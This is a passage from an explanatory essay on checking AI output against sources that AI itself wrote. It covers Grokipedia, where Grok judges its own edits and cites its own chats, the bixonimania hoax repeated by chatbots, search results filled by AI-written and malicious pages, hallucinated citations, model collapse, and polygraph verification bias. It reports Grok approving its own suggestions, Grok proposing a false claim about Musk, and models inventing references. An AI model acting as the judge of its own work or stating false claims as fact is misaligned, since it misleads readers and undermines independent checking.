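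If the detectors flagged new human-written articles as often as they flagged the old ones, about one in five of the new articles flagged was a false positive. About 4% of new articles would then be AI-generated, plus any the detectors missed, which is why Brooks and colleagues call their figures lower bounds. The flagged articles were typically lower in quality, and many promoted their own subject or took one side of a controversy.

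Those figures date from 2024 and don't measure whether the text was true. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review of what the organization learned in 2025, comes closer to measuring that. Wiki Education trains students and other newcomers to edit Wikipedia, and says it brings in about 19% of all new active editors on the English edition. It ran a detector called Pangram on the 3,078 new articles its participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or about 6%, all created after ChatGPT's launch. About half of the staff then spent a month comparing the flagged articles with their cited sources.

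Wiki Education expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the 178 flagged articles had any. More than two thirds failed verification because they cited real and relevant sources for things those sources did not contain. That figure counts articles, not individual claims, but Wiki Education adds that in most of the flagged articles nearly every cited sentence failed.

A sentence that fails verification may still be true, but its footnote doesn't provide the support it appears to. An invented source is fairly easy to expose because a search for the title finds nothing. Someone has to read a real source to discover that it doesn't support the sentence, and most of the edits that Wiki Education reverted had seemed acceptable on a quick review. Students also misread sources, and Wiki Education doesn't give a failure rate for articles that Pangram left unflagged, so we can't tell how much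 worse the chatbots were than students who wrote their own text.

The evidence on Pangram's false alarms is better. When researchers ran it on student edits from 2015 up to the launch of ChatGPT, without giving it the dates, it classified all of them as human. It did less well on bibliographies and outlines, which contain little ordinary prose. Neither result shows how much AI text Pangram misses.

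The review's newest figures are from the second half of 2025, when Wiki Education was checking participants' edits almost as they made them and emailing anyone whom Pangram flagged. Only 5% of participants set off an alert in a live article, whereas the earlier trend had suggested about 25%. The emails probably helped, but there was no comparison group, and people who know their work is being checked are a poor guide to Wikipedia as a whole. Some students also set off alerts when they copied a section of an existing article into a practice page and the section turned out to be AI-written.

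If at most 5% of Wikipedia's entries repeat a chatbot's own claims, they do limited harm to the overall score it gets when checked against Wikipedia. Suppose the chatbot matches on 90% of checks. If the entries that repeat its claims are a random mix of true and false ones, the bounds from the last section put its accuracy at 89.5% or more. If all of them could be false, its accuracy is still at least 85%. The true share for Wikipedia as a whole is probably lower than 5%, since the 2024 measurement covered only new articles and included text from more than one chatbot. But a reader looking up a recent or obscure subject is more likely to land on a new article, and a chatbot may have written all of it.

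By early 2026, according to Wiki Education, English Wikipedia had responded by prohibiting AI-generated images and generative AI in talk-page discussions, and had recently adopted a guideline against using language models to generate new articles. In August 2026, DiResta and Robertson described Wikipedia more broadly as blocking AI submissions (*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*). Enforcement depends on volunteers, who don't always agree. When Wiki Education proposed deleting some articles because their AI-written content was entirely unreliable, other editors withdrew several of the proposals.

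### An encyclopedia written by one system

Grokipedia takes the opposite approach. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, launched it on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers biased. The company's language model, Grok, writes the articles, suggests edits, and decides whether to accept its own suggestions and those from human readers.

Much of Grokipedia's first version came from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 883,858 articles, or 99.8% of the site, in the three days after launch. They split each article into overlapping passages and used a language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured how similar each Grokipedia passage was to the closest passage in the Wikipedia article of the same title. A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

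Grokipedia labeled 56% of the articles as adapted from Wikipedia, and those articles had an average similarity of 0.90 to their Wikipedia versions. Unlabeled articles averaged 0.77, but some also contained passages copied word for word. The entry on the Mejia power station in India is unlabeled, yet it repeats Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996". Two people writing separately would be unlikely to make the same error.

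If someone checks Grokipedia against Wikipedia, many of the matches come from text copied from Wikipedia, so they don't show whether the text Grok wrote is accurate. Checking Grok's own answers against Grokipedia is worse. The validation would be circular on the pages Grok wrote, and on the pages copied from Wikipedia, Grok might match simply because it learned Wikipedia's text in training.

Triedman and Mantzarlis also compared the sources the two encyclopedias cite. Grokipedia's articles are longer and cite about twice as many sources, but a smaller share of those sources are good by either standard the researchers used.

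| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources Wikipedia's editors call "generally reliable" | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they call "generally unreliable" | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without the adaptation notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| Citations to sites scoring 0.6 or more (out of 1) on an outside reliability rating | 27.4% | 21.3% |

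The first four rows use a list drawn up by Wikipedia's editors, who also choose Wikipedia's sources, so Wikipedia should do well on it even if the list is poor. This is a mild form of circular validation, and Triedman and Mantzarlis address it by adding a rating that combines several outside assessments of news sites. On that rating, Grokipedia's share of well-rated citations is 22% lower than Wikipedia's, compared with 39% lower on Wikipedia's list. The two standards sort sources differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

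Neither standard covers most of the citations. Both rate websites and don't measure whether the cited page supports the sentence, which is the test the AI-written student articles failed. Triedman disclosed that he works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, a business arm of the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, and that he did this research independently.

The researchers also found that Grokipedia cited Grok. It had 1,050 footnotes linking to chatbot conversations that users had shared on X, Musk's social network, and another 232 citing Grok's own account there. In one conversation, a user asked Grok to find damaging information about Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. Grok's long reply included a warning that some of its findings were speculative. The first section of Grokipedia's article on Verhofstadt repeated a claim from that reply and cited the conversation,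 but left out the warning.

Triedman and Mantzarlis suggest the name "LLM auto-citogenesis" for this, and say only that Grokipedia may be doing it. The loop is shorter than in the Wikipedia version, because the same system, or a closely related one, supplies both the claim and the article that cites it. It is also easier to spot, since the footnote links directly to Grok, whereas the BBC's article on the watch gave no sign of where the year had come from. The 1,050 links are rare, at about one in 40,000 of Grokipedia's footnotes. Pages elsewhere on the web that used Grok without mentioning it are harder to count.

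### Grok as author and judge

Readers can suggest changes to Grokipedia but can't edit it themselves. Grok approves or rejects each suggestion. At first most suggestions came from people, but Grok's own rose sharply in December 2025 and came to make up more than three quarters of the total, according to an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reported in CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Grok accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

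Grok did not approve every edit it suggested. It proposed adding a line to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's entry about her refusing an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the idea because the dispute was too minor for an encyclopedia. A human editor might well have made the same decision, and CJR says such choices can look like editorial restraint.

But the acceptance rate doesn't measure how many errors get through. Suppose Grok makes a hundred suggestions, of which twenty are false. Its acceptance rate would be 67% whether it accepted 67 true suggestions and no false ones, or 52 true ones and 15 false ones. It would be more useful to know what share of its own false suggestions Grok rejects, but somebody would first have to establish which ones are false without asking Grok. There is reason to expect that share to be low, because Grok is judging its own suggestions and, as the last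 section described, AI judges tend to mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves. When Grok turned down gossip about an interview, it was judging importance, which didn't require it to notice any mistake of its own.

CJR reports that on 31 January 2026, a day after a new batch of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein was released, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him. The new batch mentioned him several times, though a mention is not evidence of wrongdoing. Anyone could show that the suggestion was false, because the files were public and Grok had no part in writing them.

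People who suggest changes can also bring in outside information, but few do so regularly. In the sample DiResta and Robertson later collected, Grok's automated accounts had made 57.8% of all suggestions since launch. Thirteen people had made 42.6% of the suggestions from humans, and one of them had submitted more than 8,000 corrections. More than half of all contributors had made only one suggestion.

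### The log that changed afterwards

Grokipedia publishes a log of suggestions and decisions for each article. The company discloses little else about how Grok edits, so researchers have to judge its editing largely from that log. In the summer of 2026, DiResta and Robertson found that the log had stopped and that part of it had changed.

They first noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks, although the median decision in the site's first months had taken about three minutes. To see whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, they suggested an uncontroversial update, that SpaceX had gone public in June, but it stayed in the queue too. On the ChatGPT entry, Grok had approved twelve suggestions on 24 April, the day people submitted them, but had not decided on any submitted afterwards.

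DiResta and Robertson then examined 34,519 pages with a total of 225,496 suggestions and found no decisions from the previous three months. The freeze affected pages on famous politicians from both American parties and on a second-division football club, so it is hard to explain by subject. They also argue that a flood of spam was not the cause, partly because Grok had been approving 76.5% of factual corrections until then. But Grok itself judged those corrections, so its approval rate can't establish that they were good. The abrupt stop on every kind of page is more convincing evidence, because increasing spam would have slowed decisions before halting them.

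A frozen queue did not prove that the articles were frozen, since Grok might have been changing them without logging it. The researchers therefore used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of dated web page copies. They found about 480 Grokipedia articles with copies from both before and after 24 April, and the body text was the same in every pair. If those articles were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that Grok had changed fewer than about 0.6% of all articles between the copies. The sample wasn't random, because people tend to archive popular pages. But one would also expect most of the editing to happen on those pages, so the test is better than its size suggests. It is valuable because neither Grok nor its owner was involved in making the copies.

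The second discovery also depended on an outside copy. The Tow Center had been saving Grokipedia's public feed of edits during the site's first months. When DiResta and Robertson compared that copy with the live log for the same pages, they found that many edits once marked "accepted" were now marked "rejected". In the Tow Center's copy, for example, Grok had approved ten launch-week edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales. The live log now listed nine of them as rejected, although the article appeared to include those changes.

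The logging software probably changed the approvals by accident. Each suggestion is attached to a particular piece of text, and Grok seems to have rewritten the whole encyclopedia on 14 March. When the software could no longer find the old text, it changed the status to rejected and gave the reason that the highlighted section was missing. A researcher who used the live log to work out how often Grok accepts suggestions would now count those nine approvals as refusals, and could not detect the mistake from the log. The public feed had also stopped working by then. An archived copy from 12 January shows it working, and one from 5 March shows an error page.

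The watchman in the first section kept the logbook that his employer used to check on him, but his ink entries stayed as he wrote them. Grokipedia's software rewrote entries months after the event. Wikipedia also keeps its page histories on its own servers, but many unrelated people make the edits they record, and a reader can open an old version of an article to check whether a change was made.

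Grokipedia began to process edits again in late September 2026. ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) reports a new version, 0.3, with a redesigned page of live edits. According to Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti*, many articles now carry a note about rechecking all of their references. Grok had rechecked Barack Obama's article within the previous two days, but had last rechecked Honolulu's about seven months earlier. The site also accepted a suggestion from *The Verge* to add a video game's release date. TecnoAndroid's *Grokipedia è tornata online* reports that Grok still writes the articles and decides which of the readers' suggestions to adopt. New reference checks could remove many bad footnotes, but Grok would be judging whether sources supported its own writing.

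### The case for AI-assisted encyclopedias

Bill Adair, the founder of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, could check two Grokipedia articles without any reference work because they are about him. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), he describes one that merges his life with that of a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002. The other is about the right man, but he counted 32 errors in its 5,600 words, though he considers only seven of them outright inventions. Both articles were labeled as fact-checked by Grok.

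Wikipedia's article on Adair has 700 words and, he says, no errors. At Grokipedia's error rate, an article of that length would have four, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Adair is still dissatisfied with the Wikipedia article because it dwells on trivial events, plays down larger ones, and includes no criticism of his work. A short article can be completely accurate and still leave out most of what a reader needs. Adair thinks that Grokipedia often adds material and context that Wikipedia lacks, and that AI is good at finding obscure details online and can balance articles that need it. He recommends that Wikipedia's overworked editors learn from this.

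DiResta and Robertson say that many of Grokipedia's articles are thorough and well structured, and that an AI-assisted encyclopedia could cover more people and events in greater depth, particularly if it kept humans involved. Triedman and Mantzarlis prefer Grokipedia's account of the Canadian actress Ellen David's career, which replaces one very long sentence listing her films with a readable summary and a table. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and later became a critic of it, found the writing in Grokipedia's first version acceptable. In *Grokipedia*, he traced several of the encyclopedia's errors to bad sources, which Grok had not questioned as a person might have.

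People don't always question their sources either. Human editors left the wrong year in the article on the Casio watch for about ten years. A program that compared the footnote's date with the date the claim first appeared might have caught the error in seconds. Speed is an advantage of automated editing. When Grokipedia's queue worked, readers who submitted corrections usually got an answer within minutes.

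Students in Wiki Education's program offer a modest example of how to get some of these benefits. In seven classes in the fall of 2025, students filled in an anonymous survey when they used AI tools for their Wikipedia work. In 87% of the 102 responses, they said the tool had helped. They used it to find gaps in articles, locate sources and compare a draft with the assignment's requirements. None reported using it to draft text. The students were volunteers describing their own work for a course that discouraged AI drafting, so the survey can't show that the articles got better. But a student who asks a chatbot for a source and then reads it has checked the claim against something the chatbot didn't write, as long as the source's author hadn't relied on a chatbot either.

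## AI text in search results, research papers and training data

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can search the web for the claim or look for a research paper. Search results and research papers now include text that chatbots wrote, and so do the collections of text that companies use to train new models. A false claim can therefore spread from a web page to search results, a chatbot's answer, a journal article and a new model's training data. A reader who checks the claim will find different things at each step.

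### A disease that doesn't exist

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by too much screen time, to see whether chatbots would repeat it as fact. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts about it and put two papers on a preprint server, a site for research that has not been peer-reviewed. They made the hoax obvious by giving the lead author a surname that translates roughly as "loser", crediting the funding to a "Galactic Triad", and stating in at least one paper that it was entirely made up.

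At this stage, a reader who opened the paper would have discovered the truth in minutes. But in April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids, from people who might never have heard of the disease. The chatbots probably found it through web search, since the material had been online for only a few weeks and companies usually take longer to train and release a new model.

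In November 2024, the invented disease bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) described 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM) at a hospital in India in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*. In their discussion, they called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited one of the fake papers.

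Someone who checked a chatbot's answer in 2025 could therefore have found a hospital study that seemed to confirm it. In it, patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. But Banchhor and colleagues had sorted all 250 patients into four types, none of which was bixonimania. The only support for the disease was the footnote, which led back to the hoax.

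The journal retracted the study in March 2026. The following month, the server withdrew one of the fake papers, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), almost two years after posting it.

The case shows that a claim that readers could easily have exposed as fake at its origin was much harder to recognise two steps later. It does not prove that a chatbot's answer led to the journal article, because the dermatologists may have found the fake paper through an ordinary search. Smithsonian magazine concludes only that scientists who cited the papers had not read them. People also invented this claim on purpose, so the case can't show how often chatbots' own mistakes reach journals.

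### When AI pages fill the search results

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) tested what happens to search results as AI-written pages accumulate. They used Google to collect ten web pages for each of 1,000 search questions whose answers people had validated. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model, then wrote 20 more pages per question. The researchers added one of these pages per question in each of 20 rounds, which raised the AI share of the pool from zero to two thirds. A ranking program picked the top ten pages, and GPT-5-nano answered the question from them.

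They ran the experiment once with imitations of content farms, sites that publish cheap articles to attract search traffic. For these pages, GPT-5-nano combined several original pages into one article designed to rank well. In a separate run, it wrote malicious pages without seeing the originals, then swapped names and numbers for plausible wrong ones. GPT-5-mini, a larger model, compared every page with the validated answers. It judged 52% of the original pages correct, 67% of the content-farm pages and 38% of the malicious ones.

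The researchers also compared two ranking programs, a standard formula called BM25 that matches keywords and a language model that judges relevance.

| AI pages in the pool | Ranker | AI share of top ten | AI share of cited pages | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keyword | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| None | Language model | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Content farm, 50% of pool | Keyword | 68% | 77% | 69.1% |
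| Content farm, 50% of pool | Language model | 76% | 79% | 70.9% |
| Content farm, 67% of pool | Keyword | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |
| Content farm, 67% of pool | Language model | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |
| Malicious, 67% of pool | Keyword | 19% | 0.5% | 65.6% |
| Malicious, 67% of pool | Language model | 0.1% | 0% | 67.9% |

Content-farm pages came to fill most of the search results, but the answers stayed about as accurate as before. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy". The accuracy was real on these questions, since the validated answers did not come from the AI pages. Both rankers ranked the AI pages higher than the originals, possibly in part because the AI pages were correct more often.

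Readers become less able to check a chatbot's answer. Suppose somebody doubts a claim, runs a search and finds that eight of the top ten pages support it. In this experiment, the model that gave the answer would also have written all eight pages by rewriting the same ten originals. If it had misread an original the same way each time, the reader would take eight copies of the same mistake as separate confirmations.

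The malicious pages had little effect on accuracy, if any. The language-model ranker kept nearly all of them out of the top ten. With the keyword ranker, about two in every ten results were malicious, but GPT-5-nano hardly ever cited them. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points with the keyword ranker. That drop may be ordinary variation, since accuracy with the language-model ranker moved by up to 2.4 points between rounds even though almost no malicious pages reached the top ten. A person reading the keyword results would still have seen the malicious pages and might have been worse than GPT-5-nano at ignoring them.

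The experiment also stopped after one generation. GPT-5-nano wrote every content-farm page from the original web pages, so errors could not build up from copy to copy.

How close the real web is to these percentages is hard to establish, because any estimate depends on a detector. If a detector catches a share *s* of AI pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, the true AI share is

(share flagged − f)/(s − f)

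If a detector flags 30% of web pages, wrongly flags 1% of human ones and catches 95% of AI ones, then AI wrote about 31% of pages. If it catches only 60% of AI pages, because people have edited the text or used a newer model, the share is about 49%. Researchers can measure false alarms on pages from before chatbots existed, as Brooks and colleagues did for Wikipedia, but they have no comparable collection of today's AI pages to measure the share the detector catches. Even a perfect detector would only identify who wrote a page, and many AI pages are accurate. For somebody checking a claim, the AI share of the top ten search results also matters more than the AI share of the whole web. In the experiment, when AI wrote half of the pool, it wrote 68% to 76% of the top ten results.

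### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are short summaries, written by a version of Gemini, that appear above the search results with links to sources. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of the searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

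The researchers used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages the overview cited. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, conflicted with each other on 1.4%, and did not address the remaining 7.0%. For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although its sources described the mission as looping around the Moon without entering orbit.

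The model's verdicts seem reliable, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 they checked. But the 7.0% figure may be too high, because the researchers did not collect pages from YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and similar sites, and those pages may have contained some of the missing support. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone accounted for nearly 13% of all citations.

A reader who follows the links will therefore usually find the claim on the cited page. This shows that Gemini copied the claim accurately, but the page itself may be wrong. If an overview had stated in 2025 that blue light causes bixonimania and cited the fake paper, this method would have counted the claim as clearly supported.

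Agreement between the overview and the ordinary search results below it is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 70% of the sites that overviews cited also appeared among those results. The overview matches those sites because Gemini summarised them, which is leakage. The other 30% of cited sites were not on the first page of results, which Xu and colleagues criticise as a lack of transparency. For a second opinion, though, a site that Gemini didn't use is more useful.

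The sites cited in the overviews had an average credibility of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the first-page results, but overviews that cited more credible sites were not much more likely to represent them correctly. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports on a test by Forum AI, a startup that put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Forum AI concluded in May 2026 that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain factual errors. It graded the answers with its own AI model, and Anthropic has asked to review the data, so this result needs independent confirmation.

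Many readers won't check AI overviews at all. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which the overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users more satisfied.

### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

Grok writes Grokipedia's articles, and other companies' chatbots have begun to cite them. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), Ryan Law of Ahrefs, which sells web traffic data, counted these citations in the company's large database of AI answers.

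| Measure, March 2026 | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in AI answers | 356,200 | 24,914,778 |
| Estimated monthly visits from search | 1.3 million | 2.1 billion |

AI systems cited Wikipedia 70 times as often as Grokipedia, but Wikipedia had about 1,600 times as many visits from search. Relative to those visits, AI systems cited Grokipedia 23 times as often as Wikipedia. Chatbots may therefore be bringing Grokipedia's text to many people who would never have opened the site.

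Law also calculates that Grokipedia received 0.48 citations per page and Wikipedia 6.69. That comparison is less reliable. Ahrefs counted 737,930 Grokipedia pages, but Triedman and Mantzarlis had downloaded more than 880,000 articles in the days after Grokipedia's launch, so Ahrefs must have missed some. Ahrefs also selected the prompts in its database, and they may differ from what people ask.

AI products vary widely in how often they cite Grokipedia. According to Ahrefs figures reported by the news site Storyboard18, about 8,600 Gemini answers cited it, as did 7,700 from Copilot, 567 AI Overviews and two answers from Perplexity. Storyboard18 also reports an estimate by the marketing firm Profound that Grokipedia made up 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, though the share had been rising since mid-November.

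Much of Grokipedia came from Wikipedia. If ChatGPT cites Grokipedia for a date and a reader confirms it in Wikipedia, the reader may only have found the sentence that Grokipedia copied. ChatGPT and Gemini did not write Grokipedia, so these citations aren't circular in the strict sense.

### References to papers nobody wrote

In early 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, that a dental journal had cited his work. He did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it listed *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI, the code that identifies a publication, did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors later explained that the reference came from a language model, and the dental journal corrected it.

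Naddaf and Quill (2026) tell this story in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* and describe how *Nature*'s news team tried to measure how common such references are. The team worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. The software examined more than 4,000 randomly chosen 2025 publications from five large publishers and ranked them by how suspicious their references looked. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a publication that did not seem to exist. The references were genuine in 22, and the other 13 were unclear.

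If 65 in 4,000 (1.6%) is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications from 2025 contain an invalid reference. With a sample of this size, chance variation gives a range of about 90,000 to 145,000. The true figure is probably higher, because the journalists checked only 100 publications and the software had flagged a few hundred more. Smaller publishers may also have fewer resources for catching bad references.

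It is harder to say how many of these references came from AI, because people made mistakes when citing sources long before chatbots. The best evidence is the increase over time. Naddaf and Quill cite a study of nearly 18,000 papers from three computer-science conferences, in which the share with a possibly invented reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. In another study, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews and made up nearly 20% of the 176 references.

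As with the invented sources in Wikipedia, a search for the title should expose an invented reference. But language models often build references from real parts, such as authors who have worked together and a journal that covers the subject, so few readers will be suspicious enough to search. And if several papers cite the same invented article, a search for its title will bring up those papers, which could easily persuade someone in a hurry that the article exists.

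Invented references can also distort citation counts, which many people treat as a measure of a researcher's reputation. Cabanac's notification suggests that Google Scholar credited him with a citation for a reference that the dental researchers had not taken from his work.

Publishers already seem to catch many of these references. According to Grounded AI's chief executive, the software flags about ten times as many in submitted manuscripts as in published papers. But software that checks only whether a cited paper exists would have accepted the dermatologists' footnote to the fake bixonimania paper, which was online with a title, named authors and a DOI.

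### What models lose when they learn from models

A false claim is much harder to trace once it is in a training set. Copies of the dermatologists' paper collected before March 2026 do not include the retraction. A model trained on one of those copies could repeat the false claim about bixonimania without giving readers a citation to check.

Training on AI text can also make true information disappear. Shumailov and colleagues described this process, known as model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In an idealised example, a hospital has 1,000 scan reports, two of which mention a rare tumour. A model learns from them and writes 1,000 new reports, each with a 0.2% chance of mentioning the tumour. There is about a 14% chance that none of them will, in which case a model trained only on the new reports will never mention it either. If some do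 mention it, it could still disappear in a later round. After four rounds, with each model trained only on the previous model's reports, the chance that it has disappeared is about 47%, even though every model learned the frequencies in its training data perfectly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the damage stays limited if developers keep the original data when they add AI text. In the example, the two original reports would stay in the training set, so the tumour could become rarer there but never disappear.

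The same argument works for averages. Suppose each model estimates the patients' average blood pressure from its training data and generates a new batch of patients around that estimate. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds a new random error of the same size, and after ten rounds the variance of the estimate (a measure of its likely error) is ten times what it was with the original data. If the hospital keeps all the batches, the tenth is only a tenth of the data, so it adds only a hundredth as much variance. The total after *k* rounds, as a multiple of the original variance, is

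1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²

This is 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds about 1.64, however long the process continues.

Keeping the original data protects well against losing rare facts, but it doesn't remove false claims already in the data, such as those in the bixonimania papers.

### Contaminated medical records

This loop could plausibly develop in hospitals, because doctors use AI to draft reports and companies train medical AI on old reports. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 31.5% for the share of US hospitals that had already deployed generative AI.

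The researchers simulated the loop with three collections of real medical text: 216,307 radiology reports, 790 general clinical notes and 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients. They trained a model on the real text and had it write synthetic records. They then trained a fresh copy of the same starting model only on those records, and repeated the process until they had four generations trained on synthetic text. Because each generation started from a fresh copy, any decline had to come from the data and not from overtraining a single model.

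The table gives their results for the general clinical notes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 17 means the model is about as uncertain of each next word as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely ones.

| Text | Different words | Different medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 18,970 | 656 | 17 |
| Generation 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 81 |
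| Generation 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 214 |
| Generation 3 | 7,494 | 303 | 440 |
| Generation 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 787 |

In the radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. By the fourth generation, the sample of synthetic reports no longer mentioned any masses, nodules or fractures, but it still included common diagnoses such as pneumonia. Across the study, the rate of falsely reassuring reports tripled to 40%. Physicians who reviewed the documents without knowing which generation they came from judged them clinically useless after two generations.

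Some ordinary quality measures did not show the decline. In the glaucoma notes, the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer, but the number of different words more than tripled, which might look like an improvement. The models also became more confident about synthetic text as they became worse at predicting real notes. He and colleagues warn that hospitals usually test a model on data similar to its training data, which would make the model appear to be improving.

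Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, but the AI system that wrote their reports mentioned only eight of them. A new model trained on reports like these finds the same eight. If the hospital tests the model against the AI-written reports, the model matches the record on all 1,000 patients and appears to catch every case, even though it misses 12 of the 20. The hospital could discover this only from evidence that did not come from the AI system, such as a specialist's fresh reading of the scans or the patients' later treatment.

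The simulation is harsher than most hospitals should expect. After the first round, the models received no human writing, whereas doctors still write many notes themselves and correct some of the drafts they get from AI. One of the two language models, GPT-2, dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, although the glaucoma notes also deteriorated with Qwen3-8B, a newer and much larger model. The results are better evidence of what can go wrong and how a test can miss it than of how fast real records will decline.

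He and colleagues also tested remedies. Generating more synthetic records did not prevent the collapse, but mixing in real records and filtering out poor synthetic ones preserved much of the variety. They also want hospitals to require human review. That should help, but a doctor who reviews a draft has to notice what the AI left out, and the annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment tended to accept a model's suggestions. To mix in real records, a hospital must also know which of its records are real. If nobody marks the AI-drafted reports when they enter the system, the hospital may be unable to separate them later when it trains or tests the next model.

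## Records that miss or alter the source's errors

If an AI system leaves a collapsed lung out of a report, a specialist can look at the scan again. Police who give a suspect a polygraph test rarely have a comparable record to check. They find out whether the test was right only if somebody confesses or new evidence turns up, and the test result can influence both.

### Polygraph tests and confessions

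A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning. In the most common version, the comparison question test, the examiner mixes questions about the crime with vaguer ones that make almost anybody uneasy, such as whether the person has ever lied to someone in authority. A suspect who reacts more strongly to the questions about the crime fails.

To measure the test's accuracy in real investigations, researchers usually pick cases that ended in a confession. They compare the test results with the confession, which identifies the guilty person and clears the other suspects. Iacono argues in *Forensic "Lie Detection"* (2001) that choosing cases this way excludes the examiner's mistakes from the sample. He had made the point ten years earlier with a thought experiment, which Charles Honts and Steven Thurber quote and attack in the American Polygraph Association's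 *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019).

Suppose the police investigate 800 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and the polygraph is no better than a coin flip. They test the guilty suspect first in half of the cases. They stop testing as soon as a suspect fails, and interrogate only that suspect. One in five guilty suspects who fail then confess, and nobody else does.

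| First test | Second test | Crimes | Confessions | Results that the confessions verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspect fails | None | 200 | 40 | 40 correct |
| Guilty suspect passes | Innocent suspect fails | 100 | 0 | None |
| Guilty suspect passes | Innocent suspect passes | 100 | 0 | None |
| Innocent suspect fails | None | 200 | 0 | None |
| Innocent suspect passes | Guilty suspect fails | 100 | 20 | 40 correct |
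| Innocent suspect passes | Guilty suspect passes | 100 | 0 | None |

The police give 1,200 tests and get 600 wrong results. The confessions verify 80 results, all of them correct, so a study of those 80 cases would find that a coin flip is 100% accurate. Every confession is true and λ is zero, so the record is misleading only because it leaves out the errors.

Researchers often have a second examiner score the charts without knowing anything about the case, but this doesn't help here because two examiners usually agree on the same chart. If the first was right in every case that reached the study, the second will be right in nearly all of them too.

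Honts and Thurber object to most of the assumptions, but some of their objections leave the result unchanged. They call the 20% confession rate arbitrary and cite a US military program in which more than 90% of failed tests led to relevant admissions. At 90%, confessions would verify 360 results instead of 80, and all 360 would still be correct. They also point out that innocent people sometimes confess after failing. This would make the problem worse, because researchers would count those people as guilty suspects the test had caught.

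Honts and Thurber object that police commonly keep testing the remaining suspects after one has failed. If the police tested both suspects in all 800 crimes, 80 guilty people would confess, clearing 80 innocent ones, half of whom would have failed the test. The coin flip would then score 100% on the guilty but only 50% on the innocent.

Guilty people who pass also sometimes confess later, when the police find more evidence. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, includes such confessions in a milder example. Of 300 guilty suspects, 200 fail the test and 100 pass. Of those who fail, 30% (60 people) confess, as do 10% (10 people) of those who pass. The test catches 67% of the guilty, but among those who confess it appears to catch 86%. With the same confession rates, a test that caught 80% would appear to catch 92%.

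More generally, if guilty people who fail are *k* times as likely to confess as guilty people who pass, a test with sensitivity *s* appears to have a sensitivity of
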